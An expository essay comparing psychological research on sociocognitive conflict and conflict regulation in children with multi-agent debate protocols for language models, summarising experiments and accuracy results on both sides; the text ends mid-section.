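# Cognitive conflict and social cognition theories in the design of debate between language models

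## What do theories of cognitive conflict and social cognition claim, and on what evidence?

In multi-agent debate procedures, several copies of a language model answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The designers hope that disagreement will expose mistakes that a single copy would miss. Psychologists had a similar hope for schoolchildren much earlier. Since the 1970s, psychologists studying sociocognitive conflict, a line of research that began in Geneva, have argued that people understand a problem better after meeting someone who sees it differently. This research has definite claims and a standard experimental design, and its results are good in some areas and inconsistent in others.

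Suppose copies of a model are asked how many posts a straight 30-metre fence needs, with a post every 3 metres, including one at each end. One copy divides 30 by 3 and answers 10. Another answers 11, explaining that the post at the starting end comes before any gap. If the first copy reads that explanation and counts posts instead of gaps, its next answer will be 11.

An agent is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions and message history. In each round, every agent reads what the others wrote and answers again. The protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, what each agent sees and is instructed to do, and how the group reaches a final answer. If no agent is instructed to oppose the others, the procedure is usually called a "discussion" rather than a debate.

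Suppose a third agent also divides and gets 10. A majority vote, which takes the most common answer among agents that answered independently, now gives 10, which is wrong. The group can still reach the right answer if the agent that has it persuades the other two in discussion. The gain from discussion is the group's accuracy afterwards minus the accuracy of the majority vote on the first answers, measured over many problems. It can be negative, since two agents with the wrong answer can also talk the third out of the right one.

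AI safety researchers also use the word "debate" for a method of oversight in which two strong models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and could not settle the question unaided. The aim is for the judge to reach the right verdict even though both debaters know more, so neither debater has to change its answer. The psychology of learning from disagreement is relevant to the other kind of debate, in which the debaters are meant to revise and improve their own answers.

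### Piaget's disequilibrium and the dissenting partner

Most of this work starts from Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who treated conflict as central to intellectual growth. His best-known demonstrations concern conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. Many five-year-olds who watch someone pour juice from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one say there is now more juice, because the level is higher. They focus on one feature and neglect the others, which Piaget called centration. A child who knows that the amount has stayed the same is called a conserver.

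Piaget's account is roughly that the child starts with a rule for such situations (higher means more) and fits each new case to it. Then the child sees something that doesn't fit, such as juice reaching its old mark when it is poured back into the wide glass, though nobody took any away. Piaget called this contradiction between present understanding and new information disequilibrium, and later writers mostly call it cognitive conflict. The child can ignore the new observation, but the productive response is to rebuild the rule to cover both observations, taking height and width together so that a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. Piaget counted this step as development, not as the learning of one more fact, because the child rebuilds the rule instead of adding an exception to it.

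According to *Socio-cognitive conflict* (Perret-Clermont, 2022), Bärbel Inhelder, Piaget's long-time collaborator, distinguished two sources of cognitive conflict. A child's expectation may clash with what happens, or two of the child's expectations may clash with each other.

Physical objects alone do little to correct a child's reasoning, though. The tall glass still looks fuller however long the child stares at it, and a child can keep a wrong rule for years. In the early 1960s, the Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund tried to teach conservation by having the materials contradict the child's expectations. This had little effect, which he attributed to the absence of social conflict. In *Peer interaction*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the early literature in detail, Glachan (1983) treats this as the starting point for the later experiments with pairs of children. Piaget had suggested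 in the 1920s and 1930s that arguments between children of the same age might matter for reasoning, but he never studied the question systematically.

Willem Doise, Gabriel Mugny and Anne-Nelly Perret-Clermont, working in Geneva in the mid-1970s, claimed that a dissenting partner can cause the disequilibrium that the object fails to cause. Mugny, Levy and Doise (1981), in *conflito sócio-cognitivo e desenvolvimento cognitivo*, set out how this might happen. The partner's answer makes the child aware that other answers exist, and wanting to get along with the partner motivates the child to find a solution both can accept. The partner's answer can also help the child see what matters in the problem, even when it is wrong. A child who looks only at height may learn to consider width from a friend who mistakenly looks only at width. The child also has to take an active part, so a partner who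 takes over and does the task correctly should be of little help.

This goes further than the uncontroversial claim that children learn from each other. If one child tells another the answer, a theory of conflict isn't needed to explain what the second child learns. The Geneva group therefore had to show progress that being told the answer could not explain.

### Several things called social cognition

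The phrase "social cognition" needs some care, because psychologists apply it to research programmes that share little beyond the name.

Lev Vygotsky, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1920s and early 1930s, held that higher forms of thinking appear first between people and only later within the individual. In his account, a child reasons aloud with others and gradually turns that conversation into private thought. Perret-Clermont (2008), in *Prefazione all'edizione italiana*, highlights Vygotsky's emphasis on cultural inheritance, the concepts and language that older people hand on to younger ones. Mugny (2008), in *Développement social de l'intelligence*, states the general position of this school more strongly, arguing that communication is part of what makes up knowledge and is a greater source of it than direct dealings with the material world. Vygotsky and the Geneva group agree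 that reasoning grows out of exchange, but they disagree about what kind of partner it requires. In Vygotsky's best-known examples a more capable partner guides the learner, while the Geneva group set out to show that an equally ignorant partner is enough.

Albert Bandura's theory concerns how people learn by watching a model, meaning someone who demonstrates a behaviour, and reproducing what the model did. Bandura first called it social learning theory, and Glachan describes the early versions as relying mainly on imitation. Bandura later gave a larger role to attention, memory and expectation, and in 1986 renamed it social cognitive theory. Despite the similar name, it mostly competes with the theory of sociocognitive conflict. A child who switches to the right answer after meeting a conserver may have reorganised a system of thought, as the Geneva group argues, or may have copied the answer.

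Other research is about how people understand other minds, such as how a child works out that someone else holds a false belief, or what someone else can see from the other side of a table.

Debate between language models draws mainly on an idea shared by Vygotsky and the Geneva group, that reasoning develops and works through exchange with other minds. In this context, the term "social cognition theory" is best kept for that family of views. Some protocols also borrow from research on how people understand other minds, by asking an agent to state what another agent believes. Any claim about conflict has to explain the evidence better than Bandura's theory does.

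### How the experiments separate understanding from agreement

A child who answers "the same" after arguing with a friend may have understood conservation, or may be repeating the friend's words or being agreeable. The Geneva experimenters designed their studies to address this problem. As Perret-Clermont describes it, each child first solves some problems alone in a pre-test that establishes their starting level. Some children then work with a partner, while the control group does not. Each child then takes two post-tests alone, generally a week and then a month later.

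The argument relies mainly on the delayed test, which each child takes alone. With no partner to please or copy, mere compliance should have faded, whereas a reorganised understanding should last and extend to related problems that the pair never discussed. Glachan lists four conditions that Piaget's followers set for calling a child a true conserver: the child can explain the judgement, repeat it on a later occasion, extend it to untrained problems, and maintain it when an adult suggests the opposite. None of these is conclusive. Children develop even within a month, so the control group has to take the same tests. A child may also repeat an answer only because a similar situation prompts it.

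The experimenters openly chose conditions that somewhat favored productive disagreement. They paired children who did not know each other, so that neither had a reputation for being clever. They chose partners whose views differed but whose levels were not far apart, gave them a task that required a joint decision, and kept the mood closer to play than to schoolwork. The results therefore show what disagreement can do under good conditions, but don't provide an estimate of its usual effect.

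The founding paper is *Social interaction and the development of cognitive operations* (Doise, Mugny and Perret-Clermont, 1975). Its first experiment used a task that became standard. The experimenter arranges toy houses on a board with a coloured landmark, and the child has to build the same village on a second board that faces a different way, keeping each house in the same position relative to the landmark. Two children working together managed the task, while children of the same age working alone did not. This result shows that children performed better together, but it does not by itself show that either child learned anything.

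The second experiment dealt with learning. Children who lacked the operations behind conservation of liquids took part in a shared task that required them, and could afterwards use them on their own. Glachan reports that in Perret-Clermont's version, one nonconserver worked with two conservers and the three had to agree. More than 60 per cent of the children who became conservers gave new arguments at the post-test, which are hard to get by copying, and the judgements persisted a month later. But the two conservers knew the correct answer from the start and formed a majority, and Perret-Clermont herself pointed out that they might have imposed their view. Showing that conflict caused the learning required a partner who did not know the answer.

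### Weaker partners and pairs who are both wrong

In a study reported in 1978, Mugny and Doise had children at different levels work together on the village task. The least advanced children in such studies turn the whole village by a quarter and ignore the landmark's changed position. Intermediate children correct for one relation, either left and right or front and back, but not both. When a beginner worked with an intermediate child, both made progress. The intermediate child's progress is the more interesting result because the beginner had no better method to pass on.

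The other pairings in that study gave less clear-cut results. Two beginners together made no progress. The researchers' explanation was that both children saw the village from the same position and made the same mistake, so they had nothing to disagree about. Two intermediate children did progress, perhaps because their wavering answers gave them something to argue over. Beginners paired with a child who had mastered the task often ended up with a correct village and learned nothing from it. The expert child, sure of the answer, had built it. A theory that learning is simply information transfer predicts that this last pairing should work best. However, several other laboratories have found that nonconservers do learn from conservers, so the null result may have more to do with the partner taking over than with the partner's expertise.

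If two beginners fail because they agree, making them disagree should help. Doise and Mugny (1979) tested this in *Individual and collective conflicts of centrations in cognitive development* by seating children of the same low level opposite each other. According to *Conflits et apprentissage*, a review of the field by Buchs, Darnon and colleagues, each child placed the houses by reference to his or her own left and right, so the same faulty method produced incompatible villages. Both children progressed on the individual post-test. Doise and Mugny also found that this conflict between two children led to more progress than having a single child meet the two viewpoints in turn.

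Mugny and Doise ran the same comparison in Barcelona, and *Factores sociologicos y psicosociologicos del desarrollo cognitivo* gives the numbers. They gave the pre-test to 133 children between about five and eight, 63 from a school in a working-class suburb and 70 from a private school in a much better-off area. The comparison covers 72 of them, because it leaves out children who could already do the task. Some worked alone, copying the village from one side and then walking round to check the copy from the other. Others worked in pairs of equal level, one child on each side, and had to agree on a single village. A week later, 23 of the 33 children who had disagreed with a partner had progressed (70 per cent), against 18 of the 39 who had faced the two viewpoints alone (46 per cent). The difference is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, and there was no second post-test,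 so we don't know how long the advantage lasted.

An earlier Geneva experiment on length, summarised by Mugny and Doise, shows more clearly how two wrong answers can help a child progress. Two rods of equal length lie side by side, with one pushed forward. A nonconserving child says one rod is longer because it sticks out at one end. An adult then makes the same mistake about the other rod, saying it is longer because it sticks out at the opposite end. Together, the two answers contain what the child needs to see that the rods are equal, since each rod gains at one end what it loses at the other. Children who heard the adult's wrong answer progressed more than a control group, as did children who heard an adult give the right answer.

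In the 1981 study, Mugny and colleagues took the idea further by having an adult give an answer worse than the child's. They took 72 children aged from 5 years to 6 years 8 months, all complete beginners at the village task. After each child had built a copy, the adult built another beside it and the two compared them. Whatever the adult's copy looked like, the adult defended it if the child preferred his or her own, and began to doubt it if the child came to agree with the adult. Five groups differed only in what the adult built, with one group working alone.

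| What the adult built | Children who progressed, immediate post-test | Children who progressed, about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (child worked alone) | 3 of 14 | 3 of 11 |
| A correct village | 12 of 14 | 11 of 13 |
| A partly correct village | 8 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| A village less advanced than the child's | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| A village with no coherent plan | 2 of 15 | 2 of 11 |

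The fourth row matters for the theory because children who argued with an adult whose answer was worse than their own did about as well at first as those who saw the correct solution. Several of them built a fully correct village, which nobody had shown them, while only one child did so after seeing the partly correct one. Mugny and colleagues suspect that children who saw the partly correct answer settled for it. The children in the bottom row got the same persistent questioning from an adult and gained nothing, which rules out the explanation that questioning alone is enough to make a child think harder. Contradiction seems to help when the contradicting answer makes some kind of sense.

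The last column shows that after two weeks, only the correct-village condition still beat working alone by a statistically reliable margin. The effect had not collapsed, though. The groups were smaller because some children missed the second test, and 25 of the 33 gains that could be followed up remained. In a follow-up study, some children had a second session with the less advanced adult. On the last of three post-tests, 10 of these 14 children showed progress, compared with 6 of the 13 who had a single session. But the follow-up relied on the main experiment's control group, whose children were some months older. The evidence for lasting benefit from a weaker partner therefore comes from a few dozen children.

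Support from outside Geneva came in 1982, when Ames and Murray published "When two wrongs make a right". Perret-Clermont regards the paper as a meticulous replication of the finding that children who are equally wrong can progress when their answers are incompatible. Buchs and colleagues cite it as evidence that conflict with a real partner was more beneficial than purely cognitive conflict, in which a child meets contradictory information that doesn't come from another person. The paper is important in this literature because the Geneva group produced most of the other evidence for gains between partners who are both wrong.

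### Results that do not fit

Two British researchers reached the opposite conclusion. In 1978, Heber studied seriation, or putting objects in order of size. Some children discussed the task with a peer of equal ability, and others with an adult who prompted the right descriptions. The peers disagreed a lot, but only the children who worked with the adult improved more than a control group. In 1979, Russell compared pairs of nonconservers with pairs that included one conserver, and found that success depended on having a conserver in the pair. He repeated the finding in 1981 with a spatial task and a problem about classes, and argued that when a pair got the right answer, the child who had been wrong had usually just gone along with the one who was right.

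Glachan, who compares these studies, thinks the tasks may account for much of the disagreement between them. In the village problem, two spatial viewpoints can be combined, and neither child can easily state a rule that ends the argument. In a conservation problem, a child who understands conservation can win by explaining the answer in a sentence. Heber had made a similar point. The explanation is reasonable, though Russell's spatial task fits it poorly. It also narrows the theory, because two wrong partners would then help each other mainly where each one's error contains part of the solution.

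Imitation also remains a possible explanation. In 1975 Botvin and Murray put some nonconservers into groups with conservers and had others only watch. The watchers gained as much as the participants, which seems to count against the idea that a child must take part in the conflict. But the watchers saw children defend opposed answers, so they witnessed a conflict as well as the solution. A later study by Weinstein and Bearison, cited by Buchs and colleagues, found that taking part in an interaction helped more than observing one. Simple copying also cannot explain an asymmetry that Silverman and Geiringer found in 1973. Conservers sometimes adopted a nonconserver's wrong answer during the discussion, but that change did not last until the post-test, whereas changes toward the correct answer did.

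The standard test of number conservation also underestimates what some children understand. McGarrigle and Donaldson showed in 1975 that many four- to six-year-olds who fail the test pass it when a "naughty teddy" disturbs the counters by apparent accident. When an adult deliberately moves the counters and asks again, children reasonably assume that the move has something to do with the question. Some children who seem to lack the concept have therefore misread the experimenter, and some of the progress after an interaction may come from learning what the adult wanted to know. Perret-Clermont concedes that the pre-test is not neutral, because middle-class children tend to improve during it, before they interact with a partner. She also reports that children from poorer homes caught up with the rest after an interaction of 8 to 15 minutes, but in the larger Barcelona sample a significant gap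 remained at the post-test.

The experiments support the modest claim that disagreement between partners who are both wrong can lead to individual progress, on some tasks, for children who are ready for it. By 1997, enthusiasm for sociocognitive conflict was high enough that Zittoun, in *Note sur la notion de conflit socio-cognitif*, warned colleagues against treating it as a panacea.

### Conflict regulation

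When a partner disagrees, people doubt both their answer and themselves. How they handle the disagreement, which psychologists call conflict regulation, depends on which doubt is stronger. In epistemic regulation, they go back to the problem and try to work out how both answers could have come about. In competitive regulation, they defend their own answer because conceding would mean losing. In protective regulation, they give in because they assume the other person is probably more competent. This is close to the conformity in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, where people in groups endorsed plainly wrong judgements about the length of lines. In both competitive and protective regulation, people respond to the disagreement without re-examining the problem.

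Darnon, Doll and Butera (2007), in *Dealing with a disagreeing partner*, tested whether the wording of a disagreement is enough to change how people respond to it. Thirty-four French psychology students, 31 of them women, read a text on social categorisation and answered four questions about it by computer. Each believed that another student was reading the answers and replying, but the replies were pre-recorded. Three disagreed and one agreed, with much the same content in both conditions. Half of the students got replies about the text, such as "I thought 'randomly assigned' and 'not classified' were identical." The other half got the same objection with a put-down added, "No, you didn't get it."

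Both groups replied about equally often. Students who received objections about the text justified their answers in 75 per cent of their replies, compared with 47 per cent for students who received slights. They expressed doubt about their own answer in 30 per cent of replies, compared with 4 per cent. They also perceived less disagreement, although the number of disagreements was the same in both groups. On a short test of the disputed points, they scored an average of 2.15 out of 3, compared with 1.49 for the slighted students.

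Later writers remember the learning result, but it is the weakest of the set. With 17 students in each condition, the difference missed the conventional threshold for significance (p < .10). Darnon and colleagues call it marginal in the results section but drop the qualifier in the abstract. They acknowledge that no group had an agreeing partner, so politeness might help learning whether or not anyone disagrees. In a 2002 experiment by Darnon, Buchs and Butera, the type of conflict had affected learning only when the two partners held complementary information. The 2007 experiment therefore began by demonstrating that two viewpoints can both be right. One student looks into a box and sees a square, the other looks in from another side and sees a triangle, and the experimenter takes out a pyramid.

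Darnon, Butera and Harackiewicz (2007), in *Achievement Goals in Social Interactions*, supplied the missing comparison using a different manipulation. Students again worked on a text with a supposed partner, who either agreed or disagreed with them. Some had been told beforehand that their goal was to acquire knowledge, others that it was to outperform the rest. Students given the learning goal scored higher on the learning test when the partner disagreed, but the goal made no such difference when the partner agreed. This is what one would expect if the goal changes how people treat a disagreement, and it makes politeness alone a less likely explanation for the whole line of results.

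Conflict regulation also helps explain why some older studies found that conflict did not help. Damon and Killen found in 1982 that the more conflict there was between children discussing moral problems, the less they progressed. Darnon and colleagues point out that this study measured conflict by counting acts of rejection, which are unlikely to make a child think again. Bearison, Magzamen and Filardo reported in 1986 that only children who went through a moderate number of conflicts accompanied by explanation, between five and eight, progressed more than a control group. In Glachan's recordings of children working on puzzles, verbally countering a partner's judgement also strongly predicted how well a child later did alone. People can learn from explaining things without an opponent, so studies like these cannot clearly separate the effect of the objection from the effect of the explanation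 that came with it.

The theory would be circular if conflict counted as epistemic whenever it helped learning and relational whenever it didn't, because no result could then contradict it. The experiments avoid this by fixing the wording or the goal in advance and measuring learning afterwards. Explanations made after the fact, such as the one for Damon and Killen's result, are less convincing.

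### Predictions for any group of reasoners

Little in these theories depends on the reasoners being children, or even people. Without the glasses and toy villages, they come down to five predictions that one can test on a group of agents as well:

1. Disagreement helps beyond the information it transfers. A reasoner who has to deal with a conflicting view should improve more than one who simply receives the other's answer, and a group that discusses should beat a majority vote on its members' first answers.
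2. Two wrong partners can reach the right answer, provided they are wrong in different ways. If they share both the error and the reason for it, discussion should do nothing for them.
3. A weaker partner can help a stronger one. The weaker partner's answer has to be intelligible, though, so random or incoherent objections should not produce the same benefit.
4. How the partners handle the conflict decides the result. With the same answers on the table, a protocol that sends reasoners back to the problem should do better than one that rewards winning or agreeing.
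5. Gains last when the partner is gone. This is a hard test for an agent, because an ordinary conversation leaves the weights of the underlying model unchanged. Clear the message history and the agent is back where it began, unless someone has trained the model on what came out of the exchange.

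## How do debate protocols make language models disagree?

Most designers of debate protocols did not start from the Geneva experiments. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) described the procedure that many later systems modify. They credit the idea to *The Society of Mind*, a 1980s book in which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described the mind as many simple processes, none of them intelligent on its own. They do not cite Piaget, Doise or Vygotsky. Their everyday comparison is of one person who works out the area of a triangle in two ways and, if the answers differ, checks both until they agree. This is closer to Inhelder's clash between two expectations held by the same child than to an argument with a classmate. Minsky's book does have a distant link to Geneva, since he developed his theory with Seymour Papert,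 who had worked with Piaget, and the book discusses Piaget's conservation experiments.

The other early protocol came from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023). It draws on writing about human self-reflection and on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, and cites neither Minsky nor Piaget. *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines Minsky's ideas with social psychology research on conformity and groupthink. *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the older idea of a mental set, the habit of approaching a new problem in whatever way worked before. *Analyze–Compose–Execute* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a robot control scheme. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell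 and Liu, 2024) argues from Bayesian statistics and cites no psychological theory.

Designers borrow directly from these theories mainly in educational software, where a person is one of those disagreeing. *Your Thoughtful Opponent* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites Doise and Mugny as the basis for an artificial discussion partner. *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Constructive Controversy, a classroom method developed by the psychologists David and Roger Johnson, in which students argue opposing positions while working towards a shared goal.

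| Element of the theory | Feature of the protocol | System | Do the designers cite the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner's different answer causes cognitive conflict | Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons, then answers again | Du and colleagues | No, they cite Minsky |
| Someone has to hold the opposing view | One agent has instructions to disagree | Liang and colleagues | No |
| The way partners handle a disagreement decides what they gain | Agents have easy-going or overconfident traits | Zhang and colleagues | Partly: they cite work on conformity, but none on conflict regulation |
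| Two wrong partners can help each other if their errors differ | A filter removes similar answers between rounds | Estornell and Liu | No |
| Partners of equal level disagree when they see the problem from different sides | Each agent uses a different reasoning method | Liu and colleagues | No, they cite mental set |
| A partner can re-examine the problem, defend an answer or give in | Agents choose whether to keep, rethink or adapt their answers | Gu and colleagues | No, they cite robotics |
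| A dissenting peer causes sociocognitive conflict | An agent opposes human players who agree with each other | Kim and colleagues | Yes |
| Disagreement is most useful between partners who cooperate | A moderated agent follows rules for skilled disagreement | Tanprasert and colleagues | They cite Constructive Controversy, a related theory |

A debate system that only resembles the theory can still test it, if its designers measured what the theory predicts. Designers have usually measured accuracy instead, because they wanted better answers.

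### Copies that differ by chance

In the main experiments of Du and colleagues, all the agents are copies of GPT-3.5 with the same instructions. They can disagree because a language model picks each word partly at random, so two copies may set out on the same problem differently and finish with different answers. The protocol adds no other source of disagreement. With $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, it works like this:

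1. Each agent reads the question and writes an answer with its reasoning, without seeing the others.
2. The program gives each agent the full text of the other agents' latest answers and asks it to answer again.
3. The program repeats step 2 until round $T$, or until all the agents agree.

The usual setting was three agents and two rounds. Each question takes six calls to the model if the independent answers count as round one, as they do in the paper's illustration.

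Du and colleagues describe step 2 as reading and criticising. Their prompt for school mathematics presents the other solutions "as additional information" and requests the agent's own answer, but it includes no instruction to look for mistakes.

One of their test problems shows what the exchange could achieve at its best. The agents must work out how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Suppose three agents each make a different mistake in round one.

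| Agent | Rubies | Emeralds | Round one total | What the agent corrects after reading the others | Round two total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 175 − 35 = 140 | 2 × 175 = 350 | 175 + 140 + 350 = 665 | It doubled the diamonds instead of the rubies | 595 |
| B | 175 + 35 = 210 | 2 × 210 = 420 | 175 + 210 + 420 = 805 | It added 35 instead of subtracting | 595 |
| C | 175 − 35 = 140 | 2 × 140 = 280 | 140 + 280 = 420 | It left out the diamonds | 595 |

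A majority vote on the first answers is useless here, since all three totals differ and all are wrong. But at each step of the calculation, two of the three agents are right, so an agent can reach 595, which nobody proposed, by comparing the working line by line rather than only the totals.

The real debate on this problem, between two agents, went less smoothly. One agent solved it correctly at once. The other arrived at 40 rubies by trial and error and gave a total of 225. After reading the correct solution, it fixed the number of rubies but misread the rule for emeralds, and answered 560. In the next round it wrote that it agreed with the other agent and gave 595. The agent reworked the problem for its first revision but gave no reason except agreement for the second, so it could equally have been giving in.

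Du and colleagues also report cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer but the debate ended with the right one. In one, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40 per cent of the download, a forced restart takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The answer is 160 minutes: 40 wasted, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file. ChatGPT answered 120 because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart. Google's Bard answered 100. It ignored the wasted 40 minutes and miscalculated the second download, but it correctly worked out that the whole file takes 100 minutes. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT changed its own to 160.

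ChatGPT might have corrected its answer by taking a second look without Bard, since its first answer already included the fact that Carla must download the entire file but didn't use it. The exchange looks like the Geneva experiment with the two rods, where a child's error and an adult's opposite error together contained the solution, but a second look is a simpler explanation. In a small test on 20 problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the two in debate solved 17.

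The main results date from spring 2023, when a leading model still often made mistakes in short sums. On arithmetic expressions with six numbers, debate reached 81.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.0 for a single agent and 69.0 for a majority vote. On school word problems, debate scored 85 per cent, a single agent 77 and a majority vote 81. Each of these tests used only 100 problems, and the margins of error on the word problems were up to about four points, so debate's four-point lead over the vote there could easily be chance. Debate also used more model calls than the vote. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of exam subjects, debate raised accuracy from 63.9 to 71.1 per cent, but there was no majority vote for comparison.

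The wording of the request also affected how long the agents disagreed, a finding more useful for later designers. When the request read "based off the opinion of other agents", the agents soon agreed. When it presented the opinions as "additional advice", they kept their own answers longer, and the final answers were better. Du and colleagues found the agents rather agreeable and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so. In terms of conflict regulation, the agents' default was protective. They sometimes converged on a wrong answer and then confidently declared it correct.

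Much of the field kept the design anyway. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that researchers had mostly settled on groups in which every agent reads the others' full responses and a vote decides the outcome. They attribute this to convention, since few researchers had systematically compared the alternatives. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares groups with different personas, sampling temperatures and models, but still uses the 2023 protocol as its base.

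### Assigned opposition

Liang and colleagues wanted to fix a failure they named "degeneration of thought". Once a model has become confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. Their example is a puzzle about how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The model divides one circumference by the other and answers 3. When asked to reflect, it responds that it understood the problem, chose the right formula and calculated correctly. The correct answer is 4, because going around the large circle adds one turn.

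"Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate" suggests three causes for a model's tendency to keep its first answer when it reflects alone: biases learned in training, resistance to change, and a lack of outside feedback. The researchers made models continue for five rounds and marked by hand whether each answer contradicted the one before. Models reflecting alone seldom contradicted themselves. They resemble the child in Piaget's conservation task who keeps judging the amount of water by the height of the glass. The paper proposes the same remedy as the Geneva studies of children's reasoning, which is to add an opponent who disagrees.

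The protocol has two debaters, called the affirmative and negative sides, and a judge. All three normally run on the same model. The experimenters set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. This removes the randomness that Du and colleagues relied on to produce disagreement, so it has to come from the instructions instead.

1. An opening instruction states the question and tells the debaters that they need not fully agree, since the aim is to find the correct answer.
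2. The affirmative side gives its answer and reasons.
3. The negative side, whose instructions say that it disagrees, gives objections and an answer of its own.
4. The judge decides whether the correct solution has emerged. If it has, the debate stops.
5. Otherwise the debaters continue, for at most three rounds, after which the judge extracts a final answer from the whole record.

In one recorded debate, the models must find Alice's average speed when she walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down it at 3. The affirmative side averages the two speeds and answers 2. The negative side objects that nobody can average the speeds without knowing how far she walked. This is wrong, because the distance cancels out, but the objection moves the discussion from speeds to distances and times, and a few turns later the debaters reach the right method. If the hill is $d$ metres long, Alice covers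 $2d$ metres in $d + d/3$ seconds, which gives 1.5 metres per second. As the Geneva researchers would have expected, the partly wrong objection was useful because it pointed to a feature that the first answer left out.

However, the protocol can succeed without either debater changing its answer. The negative side has to produce a different answer, and the judge can choose the better of the two. In Liang and colleagues' translation experiments, the judge usually stopped the debate after one round, and forcing more rounds made the translations worse. Increasing the number of debaters from two to four also lowered the quality, which the researchers attributed to the models losing track of long exchanges. A procedure that generates two candidates and picks one would show much the same pattern.

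Liang and colleagues then tested four versions of the opening instruction, ranging from one that required full consensus on every point to one that required disagreement on every point. Some opposition was necessary for good results. Debaters told to disagree on every point did so 98.8 per cent of the time, but this setting was not the best. They speculate that constant disagreement makes debaters try to win instead of searching for the truth. This is the idea of competitive regulation, which they do not cite. However, the test used translations of ambiguous Chinese words, and they did not check whether the debaters had stopped examining the problem.

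The first results were encouraging. On 200 arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0 per cent alone, 27.5 with self-reflection, 29.5 with a vote over several samples, and 37.0 with debate. GPT-4 alone scored 51.0. For translations of ambiguous words, human translators rated GPT-3.5 with debate at 3.78 out of 5, above GPT-4 at 3.41. In a typical success, the single models translated a Chinese military phrase as "eat up an enemy division", the negative side proposed "eliminate", and the judge accepted it.

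The protocol has not worked well on harder mathematics. When Liu and colleagues tried it on competition problems with the newer GPT-4o-mini, it scored 62.4 per cent, against 67.3 for a single agent reasoning step by step. If the first answer is right, an agent told to oppose it has to make up an objection, and the judge may believe it. In the original experiments, when both debaters ran on the same model, the judge chose the negative side more often, by 124 to 67 with GPT-4 in all three roles. Liang and colleagues regard this as a sign that the negative side was correcting mistakes, but the same result would appear if the judge favoured whoever objected. They warned about a different bias, since a GPT-4 judge preferred the GPT-4 debater to the GPT-3.5 one. GPT-4 was also the stronger model, so that preference may have been partly justified.

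### Agents with a temperament

A less direct way to create conflict is to give agents different attitudes to it. Zhang and colleagues told some agents to be easy-going, meaning adaptable and accommodating, and others to be overconfident and resistant to other people's opinions. Groups of three ranged from all overconfident to all easy-going. The experimenters also varied whether the agents debated or reflected in each of three rounds, which gave eight possible sequences. In a debate round, the agents read one another's answers, while in a reflection round each agent reviewed only its own.

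The agents' traits hardly affected accuracy. When all three rounds were debate, the four kinds of group scored between 66.0 and 70.4 per cent on MMLU and between 46.8 and 50.4 per cent on competition mathematics. Each test had 50 questions, so each range amounts to about two questions. Groups made up entirely of easy-going agents reached agreement more readily. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training prevents a model from acting out real overconfidence, in which case the groups differed less than their instructions did.

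The order of debate and reflection mattered far more. Orders that began with debate generally did better on both tests, though order made little difference on a task about legal chess moves. In the all-easy-going group, two rounds of debate followed by reflection scored 65.2 per cent on MMLU, while reflection followed by two rounds of debate scored 34.4 per cent. The amount of debate cannot explain the gap, because it was the same in both orders. Reflection alone doesn't explain it either, because three rounds of reflection scored 62.0 per cent. Reflecting first may make an agent commit to its answer before it hears any objection, but the experiment did not test this.

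Researchers have continued to vary the temperament of agents. *When Order Matters* (2026) prompted agents to be more or less agreeable and extraverted in debates where they speak in turn. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) suggests why such prompts may achieve little. Instructions about tone altered how much agreement the agents reported, but the agents switched options in only 4.1 to 5.2 per cent of turns. Over a complete debate, they kept their first choice more than nine times out of ten. The 50 questions came from opinion surveys and had no correct answers, so the agents had less reason to switch than they would on a mathematics problem. Still, an experimenter who counts expressions of disagreement could mistake a change in tone for a conflict between answers.

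### Keeping the answers apart

Two beginners on the same side of the toy village learned nothing from each other because they made the same mistake. Copies of a model are especially prone to this problem because they share all their training. Estornell and Liu analyzed mathematically what happens when such copies read one another's responses.

They assume that a model answers by first settling on a latent concept $\theta$, roughly a way of understanding the question. Let $x$ be the question and $z_j^{(t)}$ the answer of agent $j$ in round $t$. The probability that agent $i$ gives a particular answer in the next round is then proportional to

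$$\sum_{\theta} P(z_i^{(t+1)} \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\;\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j^{(t)} \mid \theta)$$

All the probabilities are the agent's own. The part before the product sign describes what the agent would answer alone. The product has one factor for each answer the agent has read, which is how probable that answer would be if $\theta$ were the right understanding.

Suppose that an agent, on its own, considers the correct understanding ten times as probable as a tempting wrong one. It then reads an answer that is twice as probable under the wrong understanding, and the odds reasonably fall from 10:1 to 5:1. But if four agents give that answer, the formula halves the odds four times, to 10:16, and the agent now favours the mistake. The last three answers add no new evidence, but the formula treats them as independent, even though they come from the same model and probably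 went wrong for the same reason.

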